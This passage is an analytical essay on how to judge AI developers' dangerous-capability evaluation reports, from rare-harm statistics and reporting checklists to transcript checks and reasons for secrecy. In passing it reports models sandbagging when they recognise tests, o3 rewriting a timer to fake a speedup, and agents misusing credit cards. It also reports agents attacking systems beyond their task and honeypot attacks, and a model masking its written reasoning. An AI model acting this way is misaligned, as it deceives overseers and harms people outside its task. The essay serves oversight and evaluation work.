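The lower bound applies only to the task in the test, and it fails if the model saw the answers in training or exploited a flaw in the scoring.

To rule out a dangerous ability, testers usually choose a simpler task that any model with that ability should manage. If the model fails the simpler task, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. The inference is wrong if the model could cause the same harm by a route that doesn't require the simpler task. Testers who know how human attackers work may be able to list the routes, but this is harder when the worry is what an AI system might do by itself, because it could succeed in a way that no human would try.

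Rare harms are even harder to estimate. A tester would need about 3,000 trials without an incident to be 95% confident that a model causes harm less than once in 1,000 uses, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For a rate of one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trials. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million requests a day would cause harm about 100 times a day.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that if a harm is rare enough, a run of clean results could not certify safety with any testing budget resembling today's. It recommends that researchers look for other kinds of evidence in such cases instead of asking for larger benchmarks. The paper doesn't establish that real harms are this rare, only that current evidence doesn't rule that out.

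Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may underperform, so running more tests might add little information. In the worked example, three reassuring results lower the estimate to 0.3% only if the tests err independently. If the model recognised all three tests, the reader may have learned little more from them than from one.

### Whether to believe admissions of danger

Selection works differently when a developer says its own model may be dangerous. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that within about three months in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went from denying that their models had dangerous biological abilities to saying that their most powerful ones might.

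The argument for believing a company that reports a dangerous capability is that the admission creates burdens for the company. A company that says its model could help extremists make a biological weapon has to stop them from getting that help through its products and from stealing the model's weights. It pays for filters and security, annoys some customers by refusing harmless requests, and gives regulators a reason to intervene. A company whose model was harmless would gain nothing by taking on these burdens.

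Critics reply that the company does gain something, because a frightening model sounds like a powerful one. If, in the worked example, developers with alarming results always announced danger and developers with reassuring results did so one time in ten, 164 models with the ability and 152 without it would be announced as dangerous out of 1,000. The estimate would then be 52% instead of 67%. If developers with reassuring results announced danger one time in four, the estimate would be 40%. Both estimates are well above the reader's initial 20%, so admissions would remain evidence of danger even if exaggeration were fairly common.

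How often a company would exaggerate a model's dangerous abilities probably depends on the ability. Customers will pay for skill at finding software flaws, so readers could easily mistake a boast about it for an admission of risk. Companies have less reason to exaggerate other dangers, since few customers want help with a pathogen and nobody advertises a model that ignores its instructions. For example, OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it strayed beyond its authorised scope is hard to explain as publicity. The best remedy for exaggerated hacking claims is an independent test, such as the one the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

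Developers are more likely to raise false alarms out of caution than to show off. In several of the 2025 admissions, the company said only that it could not rule out a danger, which a developer might say partly to protect itself from blame if something went wrong. Once a company has built its filters for one model, applying them to the next presumably costs much less, so later admissions cost it less than the first and readers can infer less from them.

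A reader who believes an admission should then look hardest at the safeguard results, because the model's safety depends on them.

### Questions to put to any report

Few reports answer all of these questions, and a developer may have an innocent reason for leaving one unanswered. Readers can use the answers to judge how much a reassuring result should lower their estimate of the model's risk.

1. Which version of the model did the developer test, and can customers get a stronger one?
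2. Did it publish results with the safeguards off, with them on, or both?
3. How many variants, tests and runs did it try, and did it publish all of them? If it doesn't say, a reassuring result deserves less weight.
4. Did it choose the tests, the main measure and the cut-off for alarm before it saw any results?
5. How many attempts, which tools and how much time did the model have? Has anyone else got a higher score on the same test?
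6. Which tests or warnings appeared in the previous model's report and are missing from this one, and does the developer explain why?
7. If a result is missing, is there evidence that the developer ran the test? Has it published unflattering results before?
8. Did the testers look for signs that the model recognised the tests, and what did they find?
9. How rare a harm could the tests have detected, given the number of trials?
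10. Did the results come out before people could use the model?
11. If the report contains an admission of danger, would the same statement help to sell the model, and has anyone outside the company confirmed it?

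## Checking a report's conclusion, method and raw results

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model to different depths, and the evidence they need depends on what they doubt. Suppose a company reports that its new model solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges, and concludes that the model is safe to release. One critic may accept the figure but deny that a model scoring 40% is safe. Another may object that the testers gave the model too few attempts or the wrong tools. A third may suspect that the model solved more than 40%, or that it solved some of the challenges by cheating.

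| Check | What the developer has to publish | What outsiders can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the results? | The result that would have changed the conclusion, a comparison such as expert scores, and the reasoning that links scores to danger | Whether any score would have led to a different verdict |
| Was the method sound, and could someone repeat it? | The model version, safeguards, tools, number of attempts and grading rules. To repeat the test, outsiders also need the test itself and the same model | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test |
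| Are the raw results as stated? | The questions, the transcripts and the score for each attempt | Whether the model solved the problems, refused, crashed or cheated |

A report can pass the first two checks and still be false. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, a case that *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites as a warning to the AI industry. The test procedure was public and the conclusion followed from the figures, but the figures didn't match what the cars emitted in normal driving. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road.

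### Whether the conclusion follows from the results

The best-known attempt at the first check is by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch. He read the dangerous capability results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025, and found that they mostly didn't support the companies' claims. His main complaint was that companies published strong scores and then declared the model safe without explaining how they reached that conclusion.

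OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model scored close to the maximum on one, and matched or clearly beat human experts on the rest. OpenAI concluded its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices make known weapons, but didn't say what result would have shown that they could already do so. On hacking, it said its models couldn't do well enough on professional-level challenges to be dangerous, although its Deep Research product had solved 70% of them.

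Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous hacking ability in Claude Opus 4. As part of its evidence, it reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but it gave no score. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, but Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, gave no threshold.

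None of this shows that the conclusions were wrong. A model can beat experts on written questions and still give novices little practical help, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests. OpenAI may have had a good argument of this kind, but it didn't print it, so readers couldn't assess it. Stein-Perlman asks companies to report their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. He thinks this should be easy, and it seems much easier than running better tests.

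Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart proposed a stricter version in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They want regulators to make developers state the assumptions behind an evaluation and defend each one. Three assumptions matter for almost any dangerous capability test:

- The developer has thought of all the important ways in which the model could cause harm.
- The test task is a good stand-in for the real one.
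- The testers drew out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. They propose that regulators halt development if the tests show unacceptable danger or if the justification is inadequate. If they are right about current justifications, that rule would stop most frontier development immediately, so governments are unlikely to adopt it in full. Requiring developers only to state their assumptions would still help, because critics could then attack the weakest one instead of having to guess the argument.

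### STREAM, a checklist for the method

STREAM is the most detailed standard for the second check. Tegan McCaslin and seven colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability, and has 28 items in six groups:

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test bears on, the result that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
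| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how graders worked and how often they agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts and tools used |
| Model's performance | Average or best scores, the margin of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores and how the people were recruited, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
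| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements |

An assessor gives an item partial credit if the report includes a minimum of detail and full credit if it includes most of what the standard recommends. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The developer still earns credit for the item.

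STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so a company could get full marks for describing a useless test perfectly. The first version also excludes uplift studies and expert red-teaming, which are often more directly relevant to a developer's decision than benchmarks are. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a result, because the developer may have used a private version of the model, private software or private questions.

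Tom Reed, McCaslin and Luca Righetti applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Of the 23 items they tallied, at least one report fully met eight and at least partly met another eight. No report met the other seven, which included stating what evidence would disprove the company's conclusion. Individual tests met a much smaller share of the items than the three reports combined. The best-described test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

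Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI tested o3 with a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one right answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology. SecureBio later ran its own, harder version, in which a model must find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but only a reader who knew the test well would have seen that that version might hide an improvement.

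Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published human scores for the six tests and found that the model beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison favors the model on the virology test, where the experts had taken the harder version. Still, a legislator would take very different messages from "better than the last Gemini" and "about as good as an expert", and the same scores support both.

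Anthropic's report for Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for planning. One sample question, with the dangerous parts removed, would have shown them which.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, the standard they were marking the companies against. To limit bias, two of them assessed most tests separately, all three settled disagreements together, and each company could challenge the draft. The reports came out before the standard did, so low marks don't mean that a company broke a promise.

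Leon Staufer and colleagues designed Audit Cards (2025) to record the circumstances of an evaluation, which STREAM mostly does not cover. An audit card lists who the evaluators were, what they set out to test, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports omitted important parts of this information, such as conflicts of interest.

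METR (2026) disclosed several of these details with its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It worked under an unpaid agreement, had access to the model for 10 business days, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. These details help readers judge how independent METR was.

### What raw results reveal

A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a test. Without one, outsiders see that the model failed but not why. It may have lacked the skill, refused the task, run out of time or put a correct answer in the wrong format.

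Transcripts can also show that an apparent success was not real. In 2025, METR's staff read test runs of OpenAI's o3 and found that the model had sometimes cheated. In some runs where it was asked to make a program faster, it rewrote the timer so that the program appeared fast. A table of scores would have shown these runs as successes. The transcript that the Alignment Research Center released for GPT-4 likewise changed how the TaskRabbit episode is understood, by revealing that a researcher had given the model a hint.

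The largest release of this kind came from academics. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks and published all the logs. They inspected the logs with help from language models and found agents that had searched the internet for the benchmark instead of doing the task, and agents that had misused credit cards when booking flights. Anyone who doubts these findings can check the same logs. The researchers could publish everything because their benchmarks covered subjects such as coding and customer service, where transcripts wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

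Scores for each attempt also matter, because different results can have the same average. If a model succeeds in half of its attempts across ten hacking tasks, it may succeed every time on five tasks and never on the others, or half the time on all ten. An attacker with ten tries at each task would complete five tasks in the first case, but would have a 99.9% chance of completing each of the ten in the second.

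Developers sometimes publish a few excerpts from their raw results. OpenAI added examples of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning to the model's system card six days after releasing it, to illustrate what it counted as gaming a test. These examples help readers understand the category, but because OpenAI chose them, they don't show how often the behaviour happened or whether the company's graders classified the other cases correctly.

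The underlying results are sometimes wrong. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. HealthBench is public, so an outsider could in principle have caught the error by running it, but only the developer could have caught such an error on a private test.

### Proving a score without revealing the test or the model

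Computer scientists have proposed ways to check raw results that the developer won't publish. The simplest is a commitment, like the hashes that Anthropic published for its withheld reports of software flaws. The developer first publishes a hash of each transcript. A checker then picks some transcripts at random, and the developer must produce files that match their hashes.

If a developer had altered 5% of its transcripts before publishing their hashes, a checker who drew 50 at random would have only about an 8% chance of drawing none of the altered ones (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). The checker would still have to recognise an altered transcript, because a matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since the developer published the hash, not that the model wrote it.

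Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret parts, can establish that a particular model gave the reported answers. The developer first commits cryptographically to the model's weights. It then runs the test and produces a short proof for each answer, showing that a model with those weights gave it. Anyone can verify the proofs without seeing the weights. Tobin South and colleagues demonstrated this on a range of real models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), with public test questions and private weights.

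The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to generate the proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. That was a great improvement on earlier methods, but frontier models are presumably many times larger, and an agent attempting a long hacking task may produce hundreds of pages of text.

Trusted hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read, and then sign a statement of which program ran. A developer could send in its encrypted model and an evaluator its encrypted questions, and the processor would release only the score, with a signature that anyone could check. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025), and used it to run standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The developer and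 evaluator don't have to trust each other, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from chips of this kind.

Both methods can prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test measured anything dangerous, that the testers elicited the model's full ability, or that the developer withheld no worse result. They also work only for tests that a computer can grade. Deloitte's marks for the plans in Anthropic's uplift trial, for instance, came from people, whose judgement a processor can't verify. Both methods are still prototypes, and readers have to take the developers' word for the two 2026 results below.

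### A biological verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. In the executive summary, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed for new ones. It bases the CB-2 verdict on two findings, that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the tests and that it hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The summary contains no biological scores. To check whether the verdict follows, a reader has to start with the system card for Mythos 5.1.

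The CB-1 verdict in that card is easy to check. Anthropic set a mark for each of three automated tests:

| Test | Mark for a notable result | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a virus, two long tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | All 10 pathogens, with at least one method | 1 of 10 |

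Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold and applied the stronger safeguards. This follows from the results. Because Anthropic chose the cautious option, it matters little whether 0.81 is really above 0.80.

The CB-2 verdict is harder to check. Anthropic gives four weaknesses as its reasons: few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration (the model presents guesses as reliable figures), and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It doesn't attach a measure to any of them, but it does report experts' ratings of the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Two of the chemists rated Mythos 5.1 about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third chemist gave it 0.

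Another result in the same card seems to point the other way. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, gave five teams of biologists and language model specialists 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease, while the biologists on the other three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with the firm that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario.

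CB-2 is about whether a model can stand in for scarce experts, so this result matters. It doesn't refute the verdict, because there were only five teams, the task was defensive and done only on paper, and CB-2 requires a model to replace one of the world's leading specialists from design to deployment. But a reader can't tell from the card how much weight Anthropic gave the exercise against the ratings, or how well the general teams would have had to do to change its verdict.

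Anthropic is also inconsistent about which version of Mythos 5.1 it tested. It says at one point that it ran all the evaluations on the final version, but a few pages later it says that the expert sessions and several automated tests used an earlier version without refusal training. The second statement is more specific and is probably correct. Anthropic also says that the model's scientific misjudgements may be worse in the version without refusal training, so some of the weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2 could be partly due to the version tested.

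Anthropic had also updated its software for the virology test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but the order reversed on the new one, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic reasonably doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and it deserves credit for publishing both sets. But a reader who had only the first set could easily have ranked the models wrongly. In *Claude Opus 5*, his review of the Opus 5 card, Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology.

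| Check | Printed | Not printed with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The definition of CB-2, the reasons for the verdict, and the rating scale | Any measure of the four weaknesses, or the level at which they would stop counting |
| Method | The test versions, the experts' average in virology, and who took part in the exercise | The number of attempts behind the 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic leaves fuller descriptions of the automated tests to earlier cards |
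| Raw results | Each expert's individual rating, as a dot on a chart | The scenarios, the conversations with the model and the graders' notes |

Few people would want Anthropic to publish the scenarios, since the experts rated them as largely feasible plans for a catastrophe.

The definition of CB-2 also changed in 2026. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the threshold used to concern significant help to people making new weapons, and now counts only a model that can replace scarce experts. He argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and assumes, without enough support, that expertise is the only obstacle that matters. Anthropic called the change a clarification in the Claude Opus 4.8 card but a revision in its policy document. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the updated threshold. A reader who sees "not CB-2" on two cards from different months can't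 assume that the models were judged against the same threshold.

Judging Opus 5.5 by comparison with Mythos 5.1 is defensible. Mowshowitz accepted the same reasoning for Opus 5, which Anthropic had judged against Mythos 5. But a series of models could each differ modestly from the last without any of them triggering a new judgement, even if the total gain were large. A fixed scale would prevent this. The experts' 0-to-4 ratings could serve as one if Anthropic stated which rating would change its verdict.

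### A hacking test of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, citing its own tests over the previous few days and the views of experts. By the model's release on September 3, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met that level. OpenAI describes Critical as the ability to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

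Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on a harder benchmark, ExploitGym. Neither score alone could establish the verdict. A perfect score shows only that ExploitBench is too easy to measure the model, and solving 42.4% of a set of academic challenges doesn't show how the model would do against well-protected systems. This gap would be more worrying if OpenAI had declared the model harmless.

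The claims that Astra behaves well need closer checking because the decision to release a Critical model depended on them. One claim concerns the kind of behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face, when agents working on difficult ExploitGym problems attacked systems outside their task. To test for it, OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems and hid a second copy of the prize in the software that ran the test, where stealing it would take substantial effort. A well-behaved model should leave this honeypot alone, however often it fails at the real problem. With the highest reasoning setting and no production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs.

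OpenAI's conclusion is modest and follows from its results. The company writes that a zero rate doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary, because the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard challenges. The zero is also unlikely to be due to inability, since OpenAI compares the effort of stealing the prize to that of solving the easier ExploitGym problems, and Astra reportedly solves a good share of the full set.

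OpenAI's description of the method covers the set-up, the reasoning setting and the absence of safeguards, but not the number of problems or runs, or what made an attack "substantial". These details affect how strongly a result of zero attacks suggests a low attack rate. If Astra made 20 independent runs, a true attack rate as high as 14% would still produce no attacks one time in 20. With 400 runs, the equivalent rate is about 0.75%.

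OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs, but readers can work out a minimum from another result in the card, which says that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases in this test. A figure that rounds to 0.2% requires at least 400 runs, so there were at least that many if both results come from the same runs. The runs probably weren't independent, because the model would have attempted the same few problems many times, so the real uncertainty is larger than 0.75% suggests. OpenAI could have stated the number of runs, just as it gave the number of attacks (1,810) and results for up to 15 attempts for a test of hijacking attacks in the same card.

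OpenAI also says that it didn't train Astra on honeypots built to match this test, though it did penalise cheating on other tasks. This matters because a model trained on near-copies of a test may pass it without being better behaved elsewhere. On September 9, six days after release, OpenAI clarified how the test related to the training. Only someone with access to the training records could confirm OpenAI's account.

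Transcripts would let outsiders see whether any of Astra's failed runs included a probe too small to count as an attack. They might be less useful for judging what the model intended. OpenAI reports that 43% of a sample of Sol's runs contained speculation about other agents and how to reach them, compared with under 4% of Astra's. It measured this by reading the models' written reasoning. The same card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information, so part of the drop could be a change in what the model writes down.

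## Reasons to keep evaluation details secret

Anthropic had good reason not to publish the weapons scenarios it used to test Claude Mythos 5.1. That reason doesn't explain why the system card also leaves out the number of attempts behind some of the model's scores. Developers and governments give five main reasons for secrecy, and each justifies withholding only part of an evaluation:

| Reason | Conclusion | Method | Raw results |
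|---|---|---|---|
| Details would help attackers | Publish | Withhold the text of jailbreaks | Withhold dangerous questions, answers and transcripts, but publish scores |
| Questions would leak into training data | Publish | Publish | Withhold most questions and any transcripts that quote them, but publish scores |
| Trade secrets | Publish | Withhold private software, but publish the model version, safeguards and number of attempts | Withhold passages that reveal how the developer built the model |
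| Classification | Publish | Withhold whatever shows which attacks a government can detect | Withhold |
| News of progress would spur rivals | Perhaps delay until release | Withhold research techniques | Withhold results that show which research directions work |

### What evaluators should always report

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to publish as much as they safely can. The guidance is part of a series by members of the AAIMES Network, an international network of government testing bodies. It says evaluators should, at a minimum, state the test's purpose, how it works, the model tested and its settings, how uncertain the results are, and any conflict of interest.

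An evaluation's purpose matters because asking each question once may reflect ordinary use, while someone trying to jailbreak a model may ask the same thing in hundreds of ways. If a second model graded the answers, readers need to know its version, its instructions and roughly how often people checked its grades.

The guidance gives sample size as one example. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. If the test had 1,000 questions, the same 83% score would have a range of about 81% to 85%. A reader who doesn't know the number of questions can't tell which range applies, and an attacker gains nothing from knowing it.

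The institute allows evaluators to withhold datasets with dangerous content, methods of attacking a model, and test questions that could end up in training data, but it does not list trade secrets.

### Details that would help an attacker

A good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may need detailed questions and correct answers about making one. The AAIMES Network guidance suggests that evaluators keep these private and instead explain how they wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with some invented examples. A full account of a successful jailbreak also shows others how to repeat it, so evaluators should send it securely to the developer or a trusted government institute and give the public only a general description.

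The risk of helping attackers is a reason to withhold part of the method as well as the raw results, because the prompts that draw out a dangerous ability may be the most useful thing they could read. It isn't a reason to withhold the number of attempts, the time allowed or how often graders agreed. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, published the number of attempts in its hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

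Some evaluation details need to stay secret only temporarily. Details of a software flaw are much less useful to attackers once most users have installed a fix, so Anthropic could reasonably withhold Mythos Preview's discoveries in April 2026 and promise to release them later. There is no equivalent fix for a newly designed pathogen, so a biological test may have to stay secret indefinitely.

### Test questions that leak into training data

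Once test questions are public, developers may train later models on them, which makes the test unreliable. Some evaluators put a distinctive string of characters in their test files to help detect this, but the Canadian institute thinks it is generally hard to keep public material out of training data.

The institute proposes that evaluators publish some questions and hold others back. A model that scores 90% on the public questions but only 70% on similar private ones has probably seen the public set. Evaluators may need to hold back most of the questions, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar practice questions. Evaluators disagree about how many to withhold.

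Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, justifies hiding questions and answers but not scores or methods. It is a weaker argument for secrecy when a developer writes its own private test, because the developer can still train on it. The institute says impartial third parties are well suited to holding the private questions.

### Trade secrets

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) separates information about how a company built a model from information about the dangers it poses. Under its proposal, a safety incident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal reflects some knowledge of what a developer would want to protect.

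Safety information and commercially valuable information overlap. A new way of making a model follow its instructions is a safety measure, but it also improves the product, so rivals would like to copy it. The software that testers wrap around a model can be valuable too, though a developer can describe what its tools do without releasing the code.

Protecting trade secrets doesn't justify hiding which version of a model the developer tested, with what safeguards, or with how many attempts. Rivals can also measure most of a model's abilities themselves once it is on sale. The trade-secret argument is stronger for internal models, because results from AI research tests could show competitors which methods work. Anthropic used a version of this argument to defend its redactions to METR's report.

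Kolt and colleagues also note that developers may be reluctant to report because doing so could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. Neither risk gives the public a reason to accept the secrecy.

### Classified tests

National-security law can restrict a test before anyone decides whether to publish the results. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who prompts a model into working out nuclear secrets could face penalties under the US Atomic Energy Act and Espionage Act, although it is unclear how those laws apply to AI. Confirming a result can also be a crime, for example if a tester makes a controlled substance to check whether the model's recipe works.

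Governments also classify tests, such as the cyber benchmark in President Trump's June 2026 executive order. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but acknowledges that an adversary who saw the benchmark could work out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

There is good reason to hide the test problems and any results that identify them, but the actual secrecy goes much further. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the wider testing framework is also confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say who took part. OpenAI publishes a plain-language definition of its own Critical level for hacking, and the government could presumably do the same for its threshold without revealing any exploits.

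Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The article proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, so they could check a secret method without making it public.

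### News that could spur rivals

The fifth reason is the only one that could justify hiding an evaluation's conclusion. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reports that its models are speeding up its own research, its competitors may hurry to catch up. A rival government might do the same.

O'Brien and colleagues also argue that defenders have more time to prepare if attackers and hostile states don't know that a dangerous capability exists, or know but can't get a model that has it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it disclosed the model's dangerous capabilities but still restricted access to it.

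A company that volunteers news of its progress may alarm its rivals and make them rush. This is a reason to delay publishing an evaluation's conclusion, but it is weak once people can use the model and measure it themselves. It is also unconvincing from a company that advertises the same ability to investors. Kolt and colleagues predict that requiring developers to report safety results could make them less likely to rush. Both predictions could be right, because a rule that applies to every developer would also reveal which of them were cutting corners.

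### Sending different details to different recipients

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give each recipient only what it needs:

| Information | Government | Other developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs, data, computing power and planned uses | Yes | No | No |
| Test results, incidents and dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards and risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes |

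The reports would go to the government, competing developers and experts, but not to the general public. A developer would receive its competitors' reports only if it contributed its own. If a report might embarrass a company, competitors and experts could receive it without the company's name, while the government would see who had written it. Developers might also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they kept their promises.

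O'Brien and colleagues, who interviewed 66 experts, base their reporting scheme on cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw often tell the software's maker before telling the public. Finders, such as developers and outside testers, report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, who can act on them.

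In one hypothetical example, a developer finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency. Officials verify the result, and the developer tightens security and helps them find and fix vulnerable systems. A year later an adversary builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect. The scheme is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public knowledge.

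The AAIMES Network guidance is simpler and includes the public. Everyone gets enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments may receive sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer gets the detailed findings it needs to fix its model.

### What has happened in the United States and Britain

Both 2024 proposals relied on the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and built on an executive order by President Biden that required developers to report some test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested models under voluntary agreements with developers and published some of its assessments.

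In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing while the government implemented Trump's new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, though it continued to test models internally. In November, the centre, by then renamed again, was still not publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

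The British institute's work has been more visible than the American centre's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable each credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and mention none found by the American centre. But Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports, citing Politico, that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain until American officials have tested them. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but didn't get Claude Mythos 5.1.

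The US government now asks for early access to the most capable models, much as the 2024 proposals recommended, but the public gets less information from the government's testing than it did before June.

### Whether telling a government protects the public

Hickok objects that under the June order, companies will presumably learn their own scores while the public learns nothing. Journalists and academics can't find out where the threshold is or whether the government applies it consistently, and she sees no way to get the results through freedom of information requests. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, quoted by the Associated Press, argues that such decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

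A report that the public never sees can still make people safer. O'Brien and colleagues list steps a government could take, such as checking whether similar models have the same ability, using the model to strengthen infrastructure, asking DNA suppliers to screen orders better, and making the developer guard the model's weights. Fixing a flaw in the power grid protects households whether or not they know about the flaw. Bessent and Powell's warning to the banks about Mythos Preview suggests that private information can produce a response within hours.

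This reply depends on the government being competent and willing to act. Kolt and colleagues say that agencies receiving reports need good security, technical skill, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. The American centre has the skill, but developers and other agencies don't legally have to follow its advice. Transformer reports that the centre apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and that its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. If the evidence is secret, voters can't tell whether officials ignored a warning or had good reason to overrule it.

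In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its restrictions on access to advanced models. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they asked for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary". Government testers could report on a model the same way, publishing the verdict, the number of attempts and the margin of error, and keeping the questions and exploits in a classified annex.

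## Outside reviewers who see what the public cannot

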